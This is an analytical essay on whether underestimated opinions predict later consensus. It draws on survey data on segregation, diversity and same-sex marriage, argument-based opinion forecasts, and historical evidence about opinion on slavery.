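Fraternity members could see how the others voted but not what they privately thought, so a vote to exclude cast out of fear of disapproval looked sincere. A similar error can arise in a whole country if one side talks more. Suppose that 20% of whites favour segregation and 80% oppose it, but four in five supporters talk openly about the subject and only one in five opponents do. Out of every 100 people, a listener hears 16 supporters and 16 opponents, and concludes that opinion is evenly split. The gap for opposition is then 80 − 50 = +30 points, although the opponents know nothing that the supporters don't.

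Sniderman and Tetlock give a reason to think that segregationists did talk openly. They disputed the idea that social pressure had made people hide their racial hostility, arguing that many bigots are not ashamed of their views because they think they are simply describing the world. If so, the survey probably did not miss many secret segregationists. The loud-minority explanation also becomes more plausible, since people who are not ashamed of an opinion have little reason to keep it quiet.

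Loud minorities can mislead a group in either political direction. Miller describes a 1972 study by Charles Korte at Vassar College, then a liberal campus, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Korte attributed this to a conspicuous minority, the most liberal students and faculty. At Vassar the gap rule would have chosen the more conservative verdicts. The gap favoured integration in 1968 because of who was misjudging whom at the time, and a positive gap does not always favour the more liberal side.

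Evidence about what people knew could help separate concealment from hidden knowledge. In *Trends in White Attitudes toward Negroes*, a report for the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), Schwartz (1967) found that better-educated whites were more likely to favour integration. She also found that the share of whites who believed Black people were as intelligent as white people grew between 1942 and 1963. Correcting this belief might have led some people to reject segregation. But Schwartz acknowledged that educated people might have expressed more support for integration partly because they were better at recognising the socially acceptable answer. A test for a hierarchy of knowledge would therefore have to compare opponents and supporters of segregation with the same schooling.

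The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. If opponents have hidden knowledge, more people should come to share their verdict as the knowledge spreads. If opponents are only keeping quiet, their verdict is already common, so what people say in public and which customs they enforce should change first, and private opinion might not change at all. In practice the two processes overlap, because people who discover that others agree with them may persuade some of the rest.

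### White opinion after 1968

NORC had been asking since 1942 whether white and Black students should go to the same schools or to separate ones. Smith and Sheatsley (1984), in *American Attitudes toward Race Relations*, give the share of white respondents who chose the same schools:

| Year | Same schools |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 30% |
| 1956 | 48–49% |
| 1963 | 62–63% |
| 1965 | 67–68% |
| 1970 | 74% |
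| 1977 | 86% |
| 1984 | 90% |

White support for integrated public transport, equal job opportunities and Black neighbours of the same income and education rose similarly, from below 45% in the early 1940s to well over 70% by 1970. By 1984, whites had reached a consensus against segregated schools under any ordinary threshold.

Scoring a different question would have given a different result. In 1982–84, 89% of whites opposed separate schools, but in 1983 only 23% favoured busing pupils between neighbourhoods to integrate schools. Only 6% of whites objected to sending their child to a school with a few Black pupils, but 26% objected if the school was half Black and 62% if it was mostly Black. Smith and Sheatsley read this as agreement on the principle combined with resistance to strong measures. Scoring the 1968 question against busing would be unfair, because that question concerned the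 principle of strict segregation. For the same reason, a success on this question should not be treated as a forecast that whites would accept every policy meant to achieve integration.

### What the gap adds to simpler forecasts

The gap rule gets this case right, because it selects opposition to strict segregation, and white opinion kept moving in that direction. The majority rule also gets it right, because opponents of strict segregation, including people who wanted something in between, already outnumbered supporters in 1968. On the schools question, a straight line between the 1965 and 1970 figures puts support for integration at about 71% in 1968. White Americans wrongly believed that supporters of strict segregation were the majority. A reliable poll of their own verdicts would have corrected that mistake without asking them to predict other people's.

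The past trend did just as well as the gap rule, and Schwartz had already used it to make a forecast. In 1967 she extended the existing trend lines with "ruler, pen, graph paper" to estimate when 90% of whites would hold each integrationist opinion. She estimated 1981 for school integration. NORC's figure was 88% in 1982 and 90% in 1984, so her estimate was about three years early. She warned that the exercise was speculative and that a dramatic turn of events could upset it, but it gave a date and a level of support, while the gap rule predicts only which side will prevail.

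Schwartz's report contains another simple predictor, people's own forecasts. In 1957, 1958 and 1963, pollsters asked Americans whether the day would ever come when Black and white people in the South would share schools, restaurants and other public places. A growing majority said yes. Schwartz suspected that many white southerners said yes out of resignation. The question was about what would happen, not what people would approve of, so the answers are not quite a forecast of the later consensus. But they show that people could misjudge their neighbours' opinions and still expect segregation to end.

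In 1968 the majority, the trend and the gap all pointed towards integration, so a correct forecast gives no reason to prefer one of them. The case would have been informative if the gap had pointed towards integration while most whites still supported segregation. Most did in 1942, when only 30% of whites in NORC's survey favoured Black and white students attending the same schools. That was the first national survey of white attitudes towards Black people, so there was no earlier national data from which to project a trend. If interviewers had asked those respondents to predict other whites' answers, and the average prediction for integrated schools had been below 30%, the gap rule and the majority rule would have given different forecasts.

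Existing data from the South are more likely to contain an informative case. In 1942 only 2% of white southerners endorsed school desegregation. Smith and Sheatsley also report average scores on a scale that counts tolerant answers to five questions about race. White southerners rose from 1.11 in 1963 to 3.02 in 1984, while whites elsewhere rose from 2.45 to 3.70. ANES asked for both verdicts and estimates in 1964, four years before the survey that O'Gorman used. A researcher could search the 1964 data for groups of southern whites who mostly favoured strict segregation but overestimated how many of their neighbours did. Missing answers would make this harder, because interviewers mistakenly skipped the estimate question with many respondents that year. The same questions appeared again in 1970, 1972 and 1976, so the data could also show how quickly people's estimates of white opinion caught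 up with actual opinion, a delay that matters even more for same-sex marriage.

### Support for diversity today

A recent study found a similar gap on a current political question. In *Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think*, Isenberg and Brauer (2024) asked 1,001 American adults whether they agreed with 15 statements in favour of diversity and inclusion, such as that racial diversity benefits the country. Participants also estimated what percentage of American adults would agree with each statement. On average, 82.26% agreed, while the average estimate was 55.09%, a gap of +27.17 points. Unlike the answers from 1968, these estimates are proper meta-predictions. Whether participants gave their own verdict or their estimate first made no difference.

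The sample probably exaggerated the gap. Just over half of the participants were Democrats, so the sample's level of agreement may overstate the country's. In a later study, Isenberg and Brauer recruited 2,010 people to match the population on party as well as age, race and gender, and the gap fell to 12.73 points. They also used only six of the statements and added a neutral answer, so the more balanced sample may not explain the whole drop. Participants may also have overstated their support for diversity. Isenberg and Brauer think this is unlikely to explain the results but cannot rule it out.

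In the balanced sample, Republicans underestimated support by 17.4 points on average and Democrats by 7.2. In another study, people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020 each predicted the answers of one of those two groups. Trump voters were fairly accurate about other Trump voters but greatly underestimated support for diversity among Biden voters. Biden voters moderately underestimated it in both groups. Trump voters' estimates for the whole country may therefore have been too low mainly because they misjudged Biden voters.

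Isenberg and Brauer also tested the effect of showing people the real figures. They recruited 723 white adults, about half from states Biden had won and half from states Trump had won. Participants played a game in which they had to spot the false statement among three. One group saw poll results showing majority support for diversity, another saw results showing that support had grown, and a control group read about life during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who saw evidence of majority support placed more value on diversity at work and reported stronger intentions to confront discrimination, while those who read about growing support changed less.

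Conformity could explain these changes, but so could learning. In Prelec's model, a person who discovers the actual vote can work out the correct answer, because each possible answer would produce a different vote. The experiment doesn't show which process was at work. It does suggest that researchers who publish a gap could help bring about the consensus that the gap rule predicts, which would make them partly responsible for the rule's later success.

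Nobody can check yet whether these gaps predict later opinion on diversity policies, which could move in either direction. Most of the statements already had majority support in the samples, so the majority rule and the gap rule will usually give the same forecast, as they do for 1968. But Isenberg and Brauer mention that participants also underestimated support for some statements that only a minority endorsed. For those statements, the gap rule predicts agreement where the majority rule predicts disagreement. A researcher could record both forecasts now and repeat the survey in twenty years.

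## Same-sex marriage in the United States

Support for same-sex marriage rose so quickly in the United States that many Americans did not realise it had become the majority view. *A Shifting Landscape* (Jones, Cox and Navarro-Rivera, 2014) reports a survey by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a nonprofit pollster, in which 53% of adults favoured allowing gay and lesbian couples to marry legally and 41% opposed it. Only 34% believed that most Americans were in favour, while 49% believed that most were opposed and 9% thought the country was divided.

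Interviewers telephoned a random national sample of 4,509 adults in November and December 2013, and the margin of error was 1.7 points. They asked whether "Americans overall" were mostly in favour of same-sex marriage or mostly opposed to it, and repeated the question for each respondent's family, friends and congregation. Like the interviewers of 1968, they asked which side was larger and not what percentage it had, so the gap is again an estimate. Suppose that "mostly in favour" stands for 75% support, "divided" for 50% and "mostly opposed" for 25%. Leaving out the 8% who gave no answer:

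average prediction = (34 × 75 + 9 × 50 + 49 × 25) / 92 = 45.9%

gap for support = 53 − 45.9 = +7.1 points

As long as "mostly in favour" and "mostly opposed" lie equally far from 50%, the gap is positive and falls between 3 and 11 points. The gap could be negative if people who said "mostly in favour" imagined a large majority and people who said "mostly opposed" imagined a narrow one. If the two answers meant 90% and 45% support instead of 75% and 25%, for example, the average prediction would be 62% and the gap would be −9. Support was probably surprisingly popular, but by a modest margin.

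On the 75-and-25 conversion, supporters expected 52% support on average and opponents expected 39%. Jones and colleagues point out that opponents misjudged public opinion more often than supporters, and that Democrats and young adults had a more accurate picture than Republicans and the elderly. The more accurate groups need not have been better informed, because in 2013 a supporter who simply assumed that other people agreed with her was right. Ten years earlier, when 32% of Americans favoured same-sex marriage and 59% opposed it, opponents who made the same assumption would have been right.

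### Support from 1988 to 2026

According to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*, only about one in ten adults agreed in 1988 that gay couples should have the right to marry. Roughly seven in ten disagreed, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. These figures come from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of American opinion. The polling company Gallup found 27% support in 1996. In the spring of 2011, four polls found majority support for the first time. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Support in Gallup's polling reached 71% in 2022 and 2023.

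Support has fallen since then. Semafor's *Support for same-sex marriage plateaus in US* (2024) gives 69% for 2024, The Christian Post's *Republicans' support for same-sex marriage drops ahead of 10th anniversary of Obergefell* (2025) gives 68% for 2025, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) gives 65% for May 2026. Lotz's *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) adds Gallup's figures by party for 2004 and 2026.

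| Year | Pollster | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | GSS | about 10% | – | – | – |
| 1996 | Gallup | 27% | – | – | – |
| 2003 | Pew Research Center | 32% | 39% | 39% | 18% |
| 2004 | Gallup | about 40% | 54% | 48% | 22% |
| 2011 | Gallup | 53% | – | – | – |
| 2013 | PRRI | 53% | 64% | 57% | 34% |
| 2022 | Gallup | 71% | – | – | 55% |
| 2024 | Gallup | 69% | 83% | 75% | 46% |
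| 2025 | Gallup | 68% | 88% | 76% | 41% |
| 2026 | Gallup | 65% | 87% | 67% | 37% |

The Los Angeles Times attributes most of the decline to Republicans and describes the views of Democrats and independents as largely stable. But independents' support was nine points lower in 2026 than in 2025. One more poll should show whether that was a real change or noise from a small subsample.

The overall decline is also small enough to treat with some caution. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points, and two polls of that size can differ by almost 6 points through chance alone. Still, Gallup's figure has fallen three times in a row, and another pollster has found a similar change. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) reports that support for laws against discrimination has fallen from 80% in 2022 to 68%, although a majority still favours same-sex marriage.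 Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%, Down From 71% Peak* (2026) gives a much lower figure for marriage, 54%, but 13% of people in that poll were "not sure". Among those who took a side, 63% favoured legal same-sex marriage, which is close to Gallup's figure.

A 2013 forecast that a majority of Americans would support same-sex marriage has been correct so far. If consensus required 70% support, a forecast of consensus would have been correct in 2022 but wrong in 2026. The result also depends on the population. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 22,000 adults during 2025, and National Catholic Reporter (2026) notes that only Mississippi and Arkansas fell short of majority support. Most Republicans also supported same-sex marriage by 2021, but by 2024 most no longer did.

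### How a lag produces a gap

Perception lag could explain the gap in 2013 without any hidden insight. If support rises by 2 points a year and people's beliefs about it are five years out of date:

gap = yearly rise × length of lag = 2 × 5 = 10 points

The formula does not account for the merits of an opinion, so it would produce the same 10 points if the rising opinion were that the police may torture suspects or that the law should stop recognising same-sex marriages.

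PRRI's figures fit this explanation well. Support rose from 32% in 2003 to 53% in 2013, or 2.1 points a year, so a lag of about three and a half years would account for a gap of 7 points. Lags of one and a half to five years would cover the whole range from 3 to 11 points. Most surveys in 2008 still found a majority against same-sex marriage, so the belief that most Americans opposed it had recently been correct. Jones and colleagues write that public knowledge "lags significantly behind the reality", perhaps because opinion had changed so fast.

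People probably update their beliefs gradually. Suppose the public's estimate of support moves a fifth of the way towards the true figure each year. While support rises by 2 points a year, the gap between the estimate and the true figure settles at 10 points, where the yearly correction (a fifth of 10) equals the yearly rise. If support then stops rising, the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, to 8 points after one year and about 3.3 after five. During those years the gap rule would still forecast a rise, even though support had stopped rising.

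If opinion reverses, the gap between actual and estimated support eventually changes sign. If estimates lag three years behind opinion, Americans in 2026 would put support near its 2023 level of 71%. Gallup's actual figure is 65%, so the gap would be −6 points for support and +6 for opposition. Opposition to same-sex marriage would then be the surprisingly popular verdict, simply because it had been growing. A survey that now asked people for their own verdict and for the percentage who share it could check this. If the gap for support were still clearly positive, lag would be a poor explanation.

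Lag may not be the only cause of the error in 2013, because people also misjudged members of their own congregations. Among white mainline Protestants, 59% believed that their fellow congregants mostly opposed same-sex marriage, yet 57% of regular churchgoers favoured it and only 36% opposed it. Among Catholics, 73% believed the same of their fellow congregants, but regular churchgoers were split, 50% in favour and 45% against. Nobody publishes polls of a single congregation, so this mistake can't have come from an old poll result. Worshippers may have been slow to notice a change around them, or they may have inferred one another's views from the church's teaching because few people discussed the subject. If they inferred them, the error would be pluralistic ignorance of the kind that Katz and Allport found among fraternity members.

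Knowing a gay couple might count as hidden knowledge, or a private signal in Prelec's model. The share of Americans who said that a close friend or relative was gay or lesbian rose from 22% in 1993 to 65% in 2013. Of those who had such a friend or relative, 63% supported same-sex marriage, compared with 36% of those who did not. But gay people may be more open with relatives whom they expect to be accepting, in which case the support came first. An opponent could also reply that friendship creates sympathy without settling what marriage is or what the law should recognise.

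### Before supporters were a majority

By 2013 supporters of same-sex marriage outnumbered opponents, so the majority rule and the gap rule favoured the same side, as they had with segregation in 1968. Only people's estimates of public support from before about 2011 could show the two rules favouring different sides. Jones and colleagues compare their opinion figures with Pew's 2003 survey, but they give no earlier figures for these estimates. For the gap rule to select support in 2003, the average estimate would have had to be below 32%.

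Answers to a question about who should decide on same-sex marriage offer weak, indirect evidence that supporters knew in 2006 that they were in the minority. That year, 54% of supporters wanted to leave the issue to the states, and 56% of opponents wanted a national decision. By 2013 the two groups had swapped preferences. Jones and colleagues suggest that people prefer a national decision when they believe public opinion is on their side. The evidence is weak because 54% of supporters preferred a national decision in 2013, when only 46% of supporters thought most Americans agreed with them. They may have been counting on the courts.

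The gap may not have been positive in the early years, because people often overestimate the size of small groups. In the 2013 survey, the median guess was that 20% of Americans were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, while 5.1% of respondents described themselves that way. People may also overestimate how many others hold a rare opinion. If Americans in 1988 guessed that 20% supported same-sex marriage when about 10% did, the gap for support was −10 points, and the rule would have selected opposition at the start of a rise in support that lasted more than thirty years. The rule may only work for a growing view once the view is common enough for people to underestimate it.

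The survey also included a moral question that came close to providing the missing test. In 2013, 51% of respondents said that sex between two adults of the same gender was morally wrong and 43% said that it was acceptable, so the majority rule selects "wrong". Some of those who disapproved must have supported legal marriage anyway, because only 41% opposed it. Gallup asks about gay and lesbian "relations" instead of sex, and found that 71% of adults considered them morally acceptable in 2022 and 62% in 2026. If PRRI had also asked how many other people considered gay sex acceptable, and respondents had expected less than 43%, the two rules would have given opposite forecasts. The difference in wording would still have made scoring difficult, because the Gallup poll that Sherman cited leaned slightly towards acceptance only months after PRRI found a small majority for "wrong".

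### Forecasts without meta-predictions

The gap should predict later opinion better than the simplest baseline, which assumes that the current majority view will persist. A baseline forecast made in 2003 would have proved wrong within ten years, while one made in 2013 would have been right so far.

Extending the past trend predicts the direction of change better but can badly miss the level of support. Gallup measured 27% support in 1996 and 53% in 2011. Continuing that line for another 15 years gives 79% in 2026, 14 points above the actual 65%. A forecast of no change since 2011 would have been slightly closer, at 12 points too low. In 2022, however, the line was only one point off, giving 72% when Gallup measured 71%. The slowdown was hard to predict. In 2020, when about two-thirds of Americans supported same-sex marriage, Gallup left open whether support had reached its ceiling.

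The difference in support between young and old gives another forecast, because total support rises as young adults replace old people who die, even if nobody changes their mind. In 2003, 45% of adults aged 18 to 33 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 12% of those aged 68 and over. In 2013 the figures were 69% and 37%. If young adults replace a sixth of the adult population in ten years, and their support is 33 points higher, total support rises by 33 / 6 = 5.5 points. The actual rise was 21 points, so most of it must have come from people who changed their minds. The forecast also assumes that the young will keep their views as they age. In 2025 Gallup found 79% support among adults under 35 and 60% among those aged 55 and over, so the age difference still suggests that support will rise, although the recent trend suggests a fall.

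### Arguments that most people accept

The most developed rival to the gap is a theory of which arguments persuade people. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) use it in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* to forecast American opinion up to 2030. In this theory, liberals and conservatives both respond to some kinds of moral argument, while other kinds move mainly conservatives. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* lists harm, violence, fairness and liberty as the shared kinds, and names purity, loyalty and authority among the others. A conservative may change sides after hearing an argument from fairness, but a liberal probably won't after hearing one from purity. The opinion that is easier to defend with the shared kinds of argument should therefore become more common over years of everyday discussion.

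Strimling and colleagues measure this "argument advantage" as follows:

1. They ask people a yes-or-no moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder.
2. They show a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People tick the ones that justify their own answer, and then the ones they expect the other side to use.
3. For each shared kind of argument, the researchers subtract the proportion who ticked it for "no" from the proportion who ticked it for "yes".
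4. The average of those differences is the argument advantage of "yes". It lies between −1 and 1.

If people tick the shared arguments 45% of the time for one opinion and 15% of the time for its opposite, the first opinion has an argument advantage of 0.30. The measure comes out much the same whether the researchers ask people who hold the opinion or people who reject it, so liberals and conservatives need not agree about the issue for it to work. *Global directions of change in moral norms* also reports almost identical values in Greece and the United States (an agreement of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

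To turn the advantage into a forecast, the researchers use the logit of an opinion's share y, which keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%:

logit(y) = log(y / (1 − y))

future logit = present logit + (α + β × argument advantage) × years

The estimates of α and β come from past trends on many issues together. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. An opinion held by 60% in 2018 with an advantage of 0.30 would start at a logit of 0.405 and gain 0.24 × 0.30 × 12 = 0.864 by 2030. Its logit would then be 1.27, or 78%.

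The researchers first checked how well the method would have predicted opinion in 2018 on 63 GSS questions. They then published forecasts of 102 opinions for every second year from 2020 to 2030, before the next survey's results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey to 2021, and it included 60 of the 102 opinions. The table gives each method's mean squared error in squared percentage points, where lower is better.

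| Forecast | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to 2018 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| From 2012 to 2018 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| From 2014 to 2018 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| From 2016 to 2018 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| From 2018 to 2021 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |

The impressive-looking results for 2018 were not true forecasts. Eriksson and Strimling published the theory in 2015, so the people who ticked the arguments had already lived through much of the change that the method was supposed to predict from 2010. If a successful campaign also teaches the public which arguments go with which side, the measure partly reflects the later outcome.

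The 2021 result does not have that problem. Argument advantage beat the forecast of no change, which was the success criterion the researchers had set in advance, and tied with the past trend. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for the trend. On the questions about homosexuality, its error was 3.7, against 5.5 for the trend and 14.9 for no change. However, the survey had changed from in-person interviews to an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers left out 14 questions connected with the killing of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, and argument advantage then beat the trend, with an error of 15.7 against 18.3. They expected a difference between the two methods to become detectable from 2022 onwards, so the later forecasts are a stronger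 test than the 2021 ones.

Past trends also fit the theory. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support for 35 policies. But *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* explains that the theory was designed to account for the liberal drift of public opinion, so its fit to decades of such drift is less surprising than a correct forecast of something new. Same-sex marriage could be a harder test. The theory can explain the rise in support for same-sex marriage only if the arguments favour it. If they do, support should start to grow again once the effect of recent events wears off, and continued decline would count against the theory.

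An argument that most people accept may still be a bad one. Many religious traditions treat purity or authority as morally important. The theory predicts that arguments based on these values will persuade fewer people outside those traditions, but it doesn't imply that the traditions are right or wrong.

### A regression on many issues

To find out whether the gap adds anything to these forecasts, a researcher would need many issues and a regression, which estimates the contribution of each predictor while holding the others fixed. For each issue i:

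change_i = b₁ × gap_i + b₂ × trend_i + b₃ × age_i + b₄ × argument_i + error_i

"Change" is how much the logit of a verdict's share moves between the survey and the scoring date. "Trend" is how much that logit moved per year before the survey, "age" is the verdict's support among the young minus its support among the old, and "argument" is its argument advantage. If every coefficient is zero, the best forecast is no change, meaning that the majority will persist.

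The equation has no constant term, because a constant would make the result depend on which of two opposite verdicts the researcher entered for each issue. Without one, swapping "favours same-sex marriage" for "opposes same-sex marriage" reverses the sign of every term, so the coefficients stay the same. A constant would not change sign, and if the researcher always entered the liberal verdict, it would absorb any general drift towards liberal views.

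Perception lag causes a more serious problem. If people's beliefs about public opinion are five years out of date on every issue, the gap is five times the yearly trend, and the regression cannot separate b₁ from b₂ unless the lag varies between issues or the gap has some other source. Even then, polls measure the trend with error, so a gap caused entirely by lag could receive a positive coefficient just because it is a second measurement of the same trend and helps to correct the first. Using several polls from different companies in the years before the survey would reduce this problem.

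The regression would also need almost 90 independent issues to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate contribution from the gap (a partial correlation of 0.3). Strimling and colleagues chose 102 opinions, but these may amount to fewer than 90 independent issues because opinions on related subjects tend to move together. They sorted the 60 questions in the 2021 survey into only 21 themes.

A row for same-sex marriage in 2013 would not be very informative in this dataset, because the indicators probably all pointed the same way. The gap was probably positive, support was rising, the young were more supportive than the old, and the arguments presumably favoured legal marriage. A row for 2026 would be more informative, because the recent trend and the age difference now point in opposite directions.

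A positive b₁ would mean that, among issues with the same trend, age difference and argument advantage, verdicts with larger gaps later gained more support. The gap would then be useful for forecasting, but this result would not show that the verdicts were correct. Nor would it establish hidden knowledge, since conformity could produce the same pattern. A b₁ near zero would also be ambiguous. If dissenters were ahead of their time because they had noticed better arguments, the effect of what they knew might show up in b₄ instead of b₁. The researcher should therefore run the regression with and without argument advantage and compare b₁.

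## The abolition of slavery

People who suggest that dissenters can anticipate a later consensus most often cite the abolition of slavery. This case is much harder to test than segregation or same-sex marriage because nobody surveyed the public about slavery in 1700 or 1790. A researcher would have to reconstruct both people's verdicts and their predictions of others' verdicts from documents written for other purposes.

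### Substitutes for a survey

Petitions are the nearest thing to a count of verdicts. Campaigners against the Atlantic slave trade petitioned the British Parliament in 1788 and again, on a much larger scale, in 1792. *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) gives 400,000 signers for 1792, while *Anti-slavery pioneers* (New Internationalist, 2007) gives "more than 350,000". Great Britain's first census, in 1801, counted about 10.5 million people, so 400,000 signers would be roughly 4% of the population. If only adult men signed, and they made up a quarter of the population, about 15% of them signed. Neither percentage estimates how many people condemned the trade, because those who didn't sign include people who never saw a petition as well as people who refused.

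The number of petitions from a place also depended on who had visited it. The National Library of Scotland counts 519 petitions in 1792, of which 185, more than a third, came from Scotland, which had about 15% of Britain's people. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* gives most of the credit to William Dickson, who toured Scotland for three months that year on behalf of the abolitionists' London committee. A coder who used petition counts to measure public opinion would therefore partly be measuring where Dickson had travelled.

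Defenders of the trade also presented petitions, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*. The notes to *The Breakthrough 1787–92* cite a 1788 letter to a newspaper which claimed that 4,580 gentlemen had signed a counter-petition, but its writer opposed abolition. The same notes mention that in 1792 carpenters in Liverpool, a slaving port, discussed pulling down some abolitionists' houses, so abolitionists there had good reason not to sign petitions.

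Huzzey and Miller report that British and colonial subjects sent more than a million public petitions to the House of Commons between 1780 and 1918, and that clerks recorded them systematically. A researcher could therefore compare petitions against the slave trade with petitions for causes that failed, using the same rules for both.

Parliamentary votes let us calculate the share of voting members who supported a measure. In 1791 the Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88, so 35% of those voting supported it. A year later the Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords held it up. It is hard to tell how many members had changed their minds about the trade and how many accepted the second proposal because it was gradual. A vote or signature against the trade is also not a verdict against slavery itself. The Sentience Institute, a research group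 that studies social movements, dates abolition of the trade to 1807 and emancipation to 1833, and many people could have supported one without the other.

Meta-predictions are even scarcer. The poet William Wordsworth, whom New Internationalist quotes, described "a whole nation crying with one voice" against the trade. If he meant this literally rather than poetically, he was predicting nearly 100% condemnation. Actual condemnation must then have been lower, making the gap negative. The Virginia Quaker abolitionist Robert Pleasants had a very different impression of the public mood, complaining in a 1790 newspaper letter that "so many writers of the present times" condemned freedom for Black people (Pleasants, in *To the Printer*). But he was describing only writers, and most Virginians did not write to newspapers.

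### The Germantown protest of 1688

A single document illustrates how much a coder has to guess. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against fellow Quakers who held slaves. Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026) prints it in modern spelling and calls it the first anti-slavery document from the British colonies that became the United States.

The signatories clearly opposed buying, selling and keeping people against their will, except for "evildoers", and wanted slaves set free. It is less clear how many people held this verdict. Four people signed the document, but it is written as coming from the whole Germantown meeting.

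The predictions depend on which population the coder has in mind. The signatories expected agreement from the people they had left behind in Europe, since they wrote that their friends in Holland and Germany were terrified to hear of slavery in Pennsylvania. Measured against that population, theirs was not a dissenting verdict. They probably expected resistance from Pennsylvania's Quakers, because they addressed the slaveholders as "you" and asked them to explain how Christians could have the liberty to do this. One coder might put the predicted share of Quakers who condemned slavery at 20% and another at 45%, and the text gives no reason to prefer either number.

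The official answers are just as hard to code. According to the minutes quoted in Mueller's *Protest, 1688*, a regional meeting found the matter "of too great a weight" to decide. The Yearly Meeting, the highest body, thought it improper to give "a positive judgment" on something that concerned so many other places, "and therefore at present they forbear it". The National Park Service describes this as a vote not to take a stand for or against slavery, and the introduction to *Empire and American Religion* describes the meeting as declining to comment. A coder could enter the minute as acceptance, because slaveholding went on as before (0% condemnation), as a missing answer (no value), or as a sign that the meeting was divided (roughly 50%).

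In 1696 the Yearly Meeting advised Quakers not to encourage the import of more slaves, but it did not challenge existing slaveholding. It was responding to Cadwalader Morgan, a Welsh-born minister who had considered buying a slave and decided against it. Morgan worried that a "bad one" would bring more loss and trouble than profit, but he also waited for God to show him what to do and concluded that he had "no freedom" to buy anyone. The coder must decide whether to classify his verdict as moral or prudential.

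According to Mueller, the Society of Friends officially denounced slavery in 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest. A forecast of consensus among Quakers would have been wrong if scored thirty years after the protest, but right if scored in 1776.

### Patrick Henry's letter of 1773

The Virginia politician Patrick Henry owned slaves he had bought himself. In a letter of January 1773, he wrote of slavery that "I will not, I cannot justify it". The letter, as printed by the University of Chicago Press, also contains something close to a meta-prediction: "Every thinking honest Man rejects it in Speculation, how few in Practice".

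Whether Henry's verdict counts as dissenting depends on how a coder reads "every thinking honest man." If the phrase means nearly all free men in Virginia, he predicted perhaps 90% agreement and was not dissenting, but if it means a small educated circle, he may have predicted 20%, and his verdict was dissenting.

Henry's phrase "how few in practice" raises another difficulty, since what people said about slavery could differ from what they did. Milestone Documents' *Patrick Henry* notes that he recognised he was unwilling to make the financial sacrifice that ending slavery would require. A coder would record condemnation if they went by his words but acceptance if they went by his conduct. The same gap between judgement and conduct appeared in the answers of the language models that called it right to report a friend's crime but predicted that people wouldn't do so.

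SNAC's *Letter, 1773 January 18, Hanover*, an archive catalogue entry, records that Henry was replying to Robert Pleasants, an abolitionist who had sent him an antislavery book. Politeness might also have led Henry to condemn slavery more strongly than he would have among other planters. When he added that a time would come to abolish "this lamentable evil", he was predicting future events, not what his contemporaries thought.

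Both documents are also famous partly because they were published later by people who knew more about how the debate over slavery had developed. The Liberator Files' *Opinions of Constitutional Fathers* shows that an abolitionist newspaper reprinted Henry's letter in 1853 as evidence of what the founders believed. The Germantown protest was lost until 1844, when Nathan Kite published it in a Quaker periodical. Campaigners had much more reason to circulate a famous slaveholder's doubts about slavery than a forgotten planter's contentment with it. A coder who begins with the best-known documents will therefore find more early condemnation than a reader at the time would have seen.

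### Moral sentiment in old books

Computers can avoid some of this selection by reading everything in a large collection. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced the moral associations of the word "slavery" from 1800 to 1999. Their main source was a Google collection of English books containing about 850 billion words. The method has three steps:

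1. Represent each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which an algorithm derives from the words that appear near it. Words that writers use in similar contexts get similar numbers. Each decade has its own embeddings, aligned so that they can be compared.
2. Take lists of words for virtues and vices from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists published in 2009. Average the embeddings of each list to find a centre for virtue and a centre for vice.
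3. Measure how far "slavery" lies from each centre in each decade, and convert the distances into a probability:

probability of virtue = e^(−distance to virtue) / (e^(−distance to virtue) + e^(−distance to vice))

If the distances, invented here, are 2.0 to virtue and 2.1 to vice, the probability of virtue is 52.5%. If they change to 2.2 and 2.0, it falls to 45%.

Xie and colleagues found that "slavery" lay on the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved towards the centre of vice over the next two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. To check the method, they removed each dictionary word in turn and had the model classify it. Using text from the 1990s, the model classified 90% of the words correctly. Its scores for 12,293 words also correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. This is only a rough test,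 because words for pleasant things, such as desserts, don't necessarily describe virtues.

However, the ten nouns that moved most steeply towards vice include "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion". English speakers have probably not come to think that cheerfulness is wicked, so writers may have begun using the word alongside different words. The same could be true of part of the movement in "slavery", because reports of a war over slavery would place the word near words about killing and suffering, whatever the writers thought of slavery.

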